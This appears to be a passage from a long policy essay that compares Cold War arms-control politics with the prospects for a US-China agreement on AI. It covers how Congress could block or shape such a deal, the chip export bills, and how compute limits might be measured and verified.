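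Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, was the main negotiator on funding. Congress had already required the president to submit a ten-year plan for nuclear weapons along with the treaty. Obama's plan provided $80 billion for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November 2010, as Kyl held out for more, the administration raised the amount for laboratories and factories to about $85 billion.

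The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. Approval required 65 votes. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so Obama needed at least seven Republicans, and he got 13. Kyl voted no, whereas Jackson had voted for the SALT I agreements after getting his amendment. The spending plan probably still helped, because it let other Republicans say that the treaty would not weaken the arsenal.

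As conditions of its approval, the Senate also required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise American nuclear forces. He had to seek talks with Russia, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, on the gap in short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more. The second condition closely resembled the Jackson amendment, since the Senate accepted one agreement and told the president to correct an inequality in the next. Russia was not interested, and the two countries never negotiated limits on those weapons.

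Congress departed from the plan almost at once. For fiscal year 2012 it gave the warhead complex about $400 million less than Obama requested. Republicans complained that he had broken his promise, though he had asked for the money. Over the longer run, the weapons programs fared much better than the treaty. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over the following ten years.

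### The end of New START

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump at first sounded receptive, but when New START expired on 5 February 2026, he said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension. No treaty has replaced it.

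Many reports described this as the first time in more than half a century that no agreement limited the two largest arsenals. There had been an earlier legal gap, from the expiry of the Interim Agreement in 1977 until START I entered into force in 1994, though both governments chose to respect some limits during most of those years.

The Trump administration says a new agreement has to include China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 600 warheads in 2025, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have several times as many. Beijing refuses to join, saying the two larger powers should cut their forces first.

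Equal limits are much harder to apply to three countries than to two. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its arsenal. A ceiling near China's present level would require cuts that neither the United States nor Russia has offered. If China accepted a lower limit than the others, it would be accepting the kind of limit that Congress in 1972 asked the president to avoid for the United States.

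Some Americans also doubt that equality with each rival is enough. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded that the United States had to prepare to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that its planned forces were insufficient for this. Russia would be very unlikely to let the United States match both countries combined. It also wants British and French forces counted, which is the argument Brezhnev made in October 1974 when he asked for 200 extra launchers.

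## How could opponents in Washington block or reshape an AI agreement?

China discusses AI with the United States more readily than it discusses warheads, but as of early December 2026 no binding agreement between them limits either. On AI, they have a dialogue, a plan to warn each other of serious incidents, and an oral understanding about military decisions. None of these needed approval from Congress, so opponents have nothing to vote down yet. They have more influence over what a president could promise next, because Congress controls funding and may soon write limits on chip sales to China into law, and the Senate confirms officials.

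### The talks so far

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. On 25 September, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

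Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and does not include China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue, so that meeting is probably the promised follow-up.

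Bessent later described the result in two ways, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first version would cover almost everything an army does with AI, and the second only large operations. The written statements released after the talks did not mention the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

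Trump's own position is unclear. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. On 20 November he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, and also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). These remarks are compatible if he means safeguards against accidents and misuse, but much harder to reconcile with a limit on how fast American companies develop AI.

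Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Democrats will control Congress by January. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### A treaty vote

If Trump or a successor signed an AI treaty and every senator voted on it, all 56 Democrats in the new Senate would need 11 Republicans to join them to reach two-thirds.

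A committee chairman can also block a treaty by not acting on it. President Bill Clinton sent the Senate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to take it up because he wanted the Senate to deal with other agreements first. Republican leaders then scheduled a vote at short notice, and in October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against.

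Clinton had already made the usual kind of concession to win support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by promising a large programme to keep warheads reliable without testing. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty, but opponents still doubted that the United States could detect very small tests or trust untested warheads for decades. The promise did not win enough votes because many of the senators who wanted the programme were also confident of getting it without the treaty.

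A president who remembers 1999 would probably avoid the treaty route for AI. He would then have to consider whether the law lets him.

### Is AI an armament?

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, now section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, still requires a treaty or a statute for militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments. Whether it covers AI depends on what the agreement limits:

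- **Training by private companies.** A data centre that belongs to a company is not an armament on any ordinary reading, so a cap on the computing power used to train commercial models would probably fall outside the section. Opponents would answer that the same models can attack computer networks and that the Pentagon buys them.
- **Decisions to use force.** A binding ban on AI launching major operations would limit the armed forces directly. The government could still say that the ban was not militarily significant if American commanders already kept those decisions for themselves.
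- **Military systems.** A cap on the Pentagon's own models or computing power would almost certainly need a treaty or a statute.

The section has large gaps. It applies only to steps that "obligate" the country, so it does not cover a political understanding like the one in Shenzhen. It also does not define military significance. Opponents could not count on the courts either, since in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress over President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan.

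Congress has already attached conditions to a non-binding agreement. The defence act for the 2013 fiscal year set requirements for joining a code of conduct for outer space that the European Union was promoting. If the United States joined, the president had to certify that the code had no legally binding effect on American activities in space. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command had to certify jointly that it was equitable and had no militarily significant effect on American operations there. The talks on the code collapsed in 2015, so the certifications were never needed. A similar clause for AI would give the chairman a formal power to withhold approval, which Moorer did not have as chairman in 1972.

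The president would also need legal power over American developers to keep a promise to limit them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending bills, lists two that would grant some of that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Neither bill is law. A president could try to stretch emergency powers instead, but some company would surely sue. Opponents of a limit could therefore block one by keeping Congress from legislating, which takes only 41 senators willing to prolong debate.

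### Disclosure and delay

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in August 1972, while the Senate was debating Jackson's amendment. It required presidents to send Congress the text of international agreements that are not treaties. Since 2023, the State Department has had to report monthly and include some non-binding documents. These include documents likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy and those that the chairman or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing.

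The September arrangements on AI look like the kind of document the law was meant to cover. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to cover because it has no text. The law also exempts non-binding documents concluded under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, so the details of a military understanding could stay off the list if the Pentagon worked them out itself. Reporting an agreement does not block it, but under such a law Congress would probably have learned of Kissinger's private Clarification on submarine missiles before Jackson disclosed it in 1974.

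A review statute goes further because it makes the president wait. In 2015, when Barack Obama was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. It worked as follows:

1. The president sends Congress the whole agreement, including side documents, within five days.
2. Congress has 30 days to review it, or 60 if it arrives in the middle of the summer.
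3. During the review the president cannot lift the sanctions that Congress has imposed.
4. Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

The agreement arrived in July, so the longer period applied. In September opponents tried to bring the resolution to a vote and got 58 senators, two short of the 60 they needed. Obama kept the agreement with the support of 42 senators, 25 fewer than a treaty would have required. The act gave critics hearings and delay but made it easier for the agreement to survive. Trump still abandoned it in 2018.

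Congress has no law for AI comparable to the Iran act, which worked because Obama had to relax sanctions that were already in statute. Today the limits on selling AI chips to China are mostly Commerce Department rules. A president can rewrite those alone, so Congress could not use the same method to stop him from relaxing them in a deal, though bills now before Congress would change that.

### Spending bans

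The best-known ban on cooperation with China is the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia. Since 2011 Congress has used annual spending laws to bar NASA from funding bilateral work with China, unless Congress specifically authorises the work or NASA certifies in advance that it will not leak technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA made this certification in 2023 so that American scientists could apply for samples from a Chinese Moon mission.

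The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on AI and other subjects. The office's director still met Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not use spending laws to stop the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meeting.

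A similar ban on spending for AI cooperation with China could seriously damage Bessent's plan. Treasury officials could keep talking, since the Justice Department would defend them. But the Commerce Department's AI testing specialists would need money and legal cover to compare methods with their Chinese counterparts, and most would not risk breaking a spending law. Congress could pass the ban with only ordinary majorities, and a president who vetoed it would also be vetoing the budgets of the agencies funded by the same bill.

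### The chip bills

Opponents of a bargain with Beijing have made the most progress on export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put three bills into the final version of the annual defence act. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve their inclusion. Both houses still have to pass the act, and Trump would have to sign it.

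| Bill | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced AI chips | Dropped from last year's defence act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Stop sales of the most advanced chips to China | Cleared for this year's defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks on exported chips | Cleared for this year's defence act |
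| MATCH Act | Restrict chipmaking tools, and press allies to do the same | Cleared for this year's defence act |

Eastland writes that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in the revised text. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An outright ban would be much stronger than this review, which resembles the one in the law on arms sales. Congress used that law in 2019 to pass three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and its partners, but Trump vetoed all three and the Senate could not override him.

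A year ago, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got the White House to help it remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence act. A scandal has since changed the situation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at a customer that American officials suspect of smuggling chips to China. Intelligence officials believe she was a Chinese asset. Jensen Huang resigned but returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board. The defence act is also a good place to put the bills because Trump may not be able to stop it with a veto. He vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

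The bills matter to diplomacy because advanced chips are one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for limits. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article, describes the result as "law that a future president could not trade away over dinner". Trump has already made such trades. In December 2025 he allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

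The United States may lose little bargaining power for now. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, Nvidia has stopped selling them to China, and Trump has repeatedly said he does not want China to have Blackwells. But chips could be worth more in a few years, when a different president might want to offer them.

Some opponents think chip export controls will strengthen China. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he fears the same will happen with chips. He reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is fair, but Huawei's growth has more than one cause.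 China has wanted its own chip industry for years, and even Trump says China will build one if the United States does not sell it chips.

China objects to US export controls but has not let them end the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that supply Chinese companies above a set amount. China's foreign and commerce ministries both protested, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi still met Trump and called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control.

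### Nominees and witnesses

The Senate confirms senior officials by simple majority, but even one senator can slow a nomination down. In 2021 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, held up dozens of State Department nominees over Nord Stream 2, a Russian gas pipeline. He released more than 30 of them in return for a vote on sanctions, and the vote failed. In 2025 the Senate changed its rules to let the majority confirm many lower-ranking nominees together, so a lone objector can now cause much less delay. The new Democratic majority can reject nominees outright, so it will not need to delay them.

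Hearings are already having an effect. On 3 December Huang told the Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he does not appear on 17 December. His department licenses chip exports, and the senators may question him within days of Trump's next meeting with Xi.

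Nvidia made concessions before Huang testified. An industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can locate the chips for American government audits. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also listed a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security. The scandal and the threat of legislation surely mattered more than any one hearing, but the hearing gave the company a deadline for having something to show.

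### Who would object, and what they might want

Members of both parties who want to deny China advanced chips would object to offering those chips in exchange for an agreement. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," Scott said in the hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told reporters that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". These members do not necessarily oppose limits on AI. Warren, for example, could support a strict agreement with China and still oppose selling it any Blackwell chips.

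Trump and some of his officials would object to limits on American developers. Even Bessent, the main advocate of the dialogue, says American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In 1972 Nixon wanted the agreement and had to manage the hawks, but Trump may himself be the main opponent of the strongest limits on AI.

The Pentagon's likely objections have to be inferred. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and lets the department decide what is appropriate. The Pentagon could accept Bessent's narrower formula about major operations. It would have trouble accepting the wider one, because an automatic defence against incoming missiles may have only seconds to fire. American officers would also ask how to verify China's compliance. Kitsch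 Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Companies disagree with one another. Nvidia wants to sell as widely as the government will let it, and Huang's first principle for policy is that the world's AI should run on American technology. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against it. Developers have other worries, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". A company can believe that and still fight a rule that favours its rivals.

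An agreement could also lose votes for being too weak. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would pause it until a federal agency is in place to protect the public. They might accept a modest agreement as a start or attack it as an excuse for doing nothing more.

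| Who | What they would resist | What they might ask for (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Members who want to deny China chips | Advanced chips as payment for limits | Chip bans in law and tracking of every exported chip |
| Trump and officials focused on the American lead | Limits on American developers | An agreement confined to accidents and military use |
| The Pentagon | Limits on its own systems | An exemption for classified work, and more money for computing and intelligence |
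| Nvidia and other chipmakers | Lost sales and costly tracking | Easier exports to friendly countries |
| AI developers | Rules that bind them but not their rivals | One federal standard in place of state laws |
| Members who want a pause | An agreement without real limits | Federal power to stop dangerous models, and mandatory incident reports |

Some of these demands, such as more money for the Pentagon and stricter chip tracking, would be easy to meet together. But a single federal standard would set AI developers against many Democrats. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues.

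### Can hawks improve an agreement?

Hawks often demand better verification, and an AI agreement would need it. A limit on the computing power used for training means little unless each government can find out roughly how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. The Chip Security Act would give Washington part of that information. Its supporters want to stop smuggling, but a president could later use the same records to check an agreement. Nvidia's new software suggests that some of the technical objections were weaker than the industry claimed, though it has not yet been shown to work against a customer determined to defeat it.

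A hard opening demand can also turn into a good treaty. In 1981 Richard Perle, a former Senate aide to Jackson who was by then a Pentagon official, pushed for a limit of zero on intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought he had designed the proposal to fail, but it became the basis of the 1987 treaty, which also let each side inspect the other's territory. The treaty took a new Soviet leader to achieve, so it would be a mistake to rely on this happening again.

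The chip bills partly work against each other. Tracking covers American chips, so the fewer of them China can buy, the less of its computing power Washington can see. Huawei has no reason to install Nvidia's tracking software on its own chips. Tracking would remain useful in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies have rented American chips, but monitoring China's own data centres would require inspectors or some new technical method.

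Chinese negotiators would then ask for the same access in the United States. The Americans faced this problem in 1987. They had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site at any time, but when Moscow began to agree, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would be visiting them too, and Washington settled for narrower inspection rights. OpenAI or Nvidia would have the same reasons to keep Chinese inspectors out, and the members of Congress who demand the strictest checks on China would probably be the first to support them.

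## Could limits on AI meet a demand for equality?

Equal limits on AI would have to apply to something countable. The obvious candidate is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, because it comes from large numbers of expensive, specialised chips. According to published estimates, the United States has between five and fourteen times as much compute as China. An equal limit would therefore take away the American lead, making equality an awkward demand for American hawks.

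### What could negotiators count?

| Candidate | Can outsiders measure it? | Could a rival verify a limit? | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or total compute | Roughly, from sales and customs records | At declared sites, but hidden chips are a serious problem | United States, by a wide margin |
| Power capacity of data centres | Fairly well, from satellite images | Yes, for large sites | United States in AI sites, China in total electricity |
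| Compute per training run | Only with the developer's records | Only with access to the chips | United States |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, by testing a model they can use | Not for a secret model | United States, by less |
| Automated researchers | No agreed unit exists | Barely | Probably the United States |
| Military uses | No | Barely | Unknown |

The usual unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's.

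The size of the gap depends heavily on the unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, a ratio of about one to four. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so in H100-equivalents the same output is 880,000 against 23 million, or one to 26. A ceiling on the number of chips would favour the country with better chips, just as a ceiling on launchers favoured the country with more warheads on each missile. H100-equivalents are a fairer unit, but they leave out memory, software and the connections between chips. Epoch thinks Huawei's best chip and one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters a great deal for running finished models.

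Negotiators would also have to decide which chips to count for each country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the capacity of large AI systems in early 2025 and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, or seven to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts by ownership, gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025 and five American companies more than 70 percent, or about fourteen to one.

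The ownership figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8 percent. The gap between the low and high estimates is about two-thirds of China's total, counting the median estimate of smuggled chips. By comparison, the May 1972 dispute over diesel submarines concerned less than 3 percent of the Soviet force. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because so little information about Chinese computing is public.

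Rented chips would revive the SALT dispute over what counts towards each side's total. Moscow wanted to count American aircraft in Europe and the submarines of America's allies. Beijing could just as reasonably ask to count data centres in countries allied with Washington, and Washington would want to count the chips that Chinese companies rent in South-East Asia.

A ceiling on total compute would also be a blunt way to slow the most advanced AI. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so much of the burden would fall on other companies.

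Verifying any such limit means checking that a country's declarations are both correct and complete, a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency makes and that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies to computing. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared building, but showing that no undeclared building exists is much harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which examines how the United States and China might check each other, assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating. That seems a sensible assumption for a technology both countries consider decisive.

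Power capacity is AI's closest equivalent to a missile silo. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's analysts worked partly from satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment. The site has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This method would probably miss a small cluster in an ordinary building.

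Chinese hawks would surely notice that an equal cap on power would favor the United States. It would preserve an American lead in compute for as long as American chips did more work per megawatt. Efficiency can vary widely between chips, and Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its Blackwell chips. The cap would also waste one of China's advantages, because China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

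**Capability thresholds** concern what a model can do, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a secure network. Testers can measure some of this if a developer gives them the model, but not if the government hides it. A threshold would also bind whoever reached it first, probably an American company, though KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) notes that Chinese models are, by some measures, just as capable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

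**Automated researchers** are AI systems that do AI research themselves. They may matter more than any other item in the table, but they are the least suitable to count. Anyone with the chips can start another copy in moments, and ten copies of a weak model may be less useful than one copy of a strong one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that AI systems are much harder to find than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. Monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, though. A limit on the computing power each country gives to such systems would be more practical, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for.

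**Military uses** are easy to make equal on paper because each country can promise the same conduct. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions is such a promise, so it has no totals that could show senators the United States was behind. But the records look much the same whether an officer makes a decision or approves whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could drift into relying on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

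### A freeze, a high ceiling and a low one

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20, which matches the early-2025 estimate by location. On the customs estimate, China would have about 14.

| Agreement | United States | China | What Washington's hawks would attack | What Beijing's hawks would attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | The United States stops growing while its lead is widening | China accepts second place |
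| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | China may grow fivefold and catch up | China wins a right it lacks the chips to use |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | The United States gives up 80 percent | China stops just as its own chip industry expands |

China has 14 percent as much compute as the United States, so an equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States to give up 86 percent of its compute. Private companies with customers own most of that compute, so no president could easily promise to give it up.

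The high ceiling resembles the equal aggregates that the Joint Chiefs proposed in 1971, when they wanted permission for weapons the United States had no plans to build. This time China would have the unused permission. Worldwide quarterly sales of AI chips have grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a stock of compute growing at that rate would grow fivefold in about 21 months. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028 if it relies on Chinese-made memory. Chinese negotiators would probably answer that equal limits meant little while American export controls remained.

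A freeze would have the same problem with its cut-off date as the Interim Agreement did. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, so a few months' delay would change the totals far more than it did in 1971. Both countries would have a strong incentive to buy chips until the cut-off date.

Negotiators could also write an explicitly unequal ratio into the treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. It held for more than a decade, but Japanese naval hawks resented the lower figure, and Japan left at the end of 1936. China would find a ratio of five to one far harder to accept than Japan found five to three.

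### When American hawks defend inequality

In 1972 Jackson demanded equality in launchers, where the United States trailed, and would not accept its lead in warheads as compensation. A senator who applied the wording of his amendment to AI would have little reason to object to a freeze, because a limit of 100 for the United States and 20 for China would not leave the United States inferior. China would be the side that had to argue for equal limits.

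*MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI diplomacy, describes why China would demand equality in limits on AI. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. They remember the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century and fear a deal that would lock China into second-tier status. Some also suspect that American companies use talk of safety to control the technology.

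A Chinese official would have one good argument for a freeze, which is that the United States is adding compute far faster than China, so a freeze would mainly restrain the Americans. Kissinger's staff made the same kind of argument when they compared the Interim Agreement with what would happen without one. American hawks might reject a five-to-one agreement, even though it looks like a victory, because it would mainly restrain their own side.

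Many influential Americans already defend an unequal balance on its merits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025) told senators on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 at the earliest. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on that.

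These positions could change if the measure changed. A critic who wanted to show that the United States was falling behind could count electricity instead of chips. Jackson changed his definition of equality during the 1972 debate, and AI offers more measures than he had.

### The same rule for every training run

A limit on each training run avoids comparing national totals. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the same limits for everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft would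 work as follows:

1. Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
3. Smaller runs are free of controls.
4. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place must keep them in a monitored facility.

The last rule supports the first. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision, so sixteen of them working at half their peak speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in about a week, so a small unmonitored group could carry out runs that are supposed to need approval.

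The same rules would affect the two countries differently. The draft's cap is below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and of gpt-oss-120B, an American one, so developers in both countries would have to stop training at that scale. The United States would lose more, because extra chips help most in the largest training runs. It would still have at least five times as much compute as China for running existing models and for permitted training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and accept this because they think a race would be worse.

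Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After about 18 months at that rate, a country with 20 units of compute could do what takes 100 units today. The leader would improve too, so the ratio might not change, but the limit would not freeze what either country's AI could do. MIRVs weakened the launcher limits of 1972 in a similar way. Algorithms are worse in one respect, because a better method can spread to every existing chip as software.

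Some advances also come suddenly. The same researchers report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, which is probably the hardest part of their plan to verify. Scher's 2026 study cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters this small. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need enough chips to attract attention. But a government could do much of the early work in secret.

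Scher lists 28 ways to look for forbidden research, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors, interviews with researchers and AI systems that review code. He speculates that a credible ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Monitoring might have to cover tens of thousands of people. American hawks would worry that a Chinese government laboratory could do the remaining work while American companies followed their lawyers' advice to comply. Chinese officials would have the same worry about secret American projects.

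### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The simplest equal limit is zero. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid every party to develop superintelligence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also set a limit of zero for both sides, but it covered existing missiles that they could identify and destroy. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the draft also has to forbid activities that "materially advance toward" one. Negotiators would then still have to argue about chips, training runs and research.

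Besides numerical limits, Scher and colleagues propose a governing council with the United States and China as founding members, although the United States has far more compute. That status might help a Chinese leader answer the charge of accepting second place. The researchers propose starting with transparency measures and adding limits later, because they see no political will for the full plan.

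The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the opposite view. The free-market think tank supports talks with Beijing but opposes any enforceable limits, because rivals could use the time to catch up with or overtake American companies. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a warning about where talks can lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent made a related argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The left-leaning Center for American Progress, which quoted him, thinks the administration should at least raise the subject with Beijing. Bessent's objection is a good one against an American pause alone, but it does not apply to an agreement that also binds China.

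*America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, considers instead whether the United States could slow down by itself. It notes that the case for global coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake. If the American lead is long enough, Washington can use some of it to slow down without a treaty, and nobody has to define equality. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. That would be too short for the years of safety research they have in mind, though it might be enough for a particular problem.

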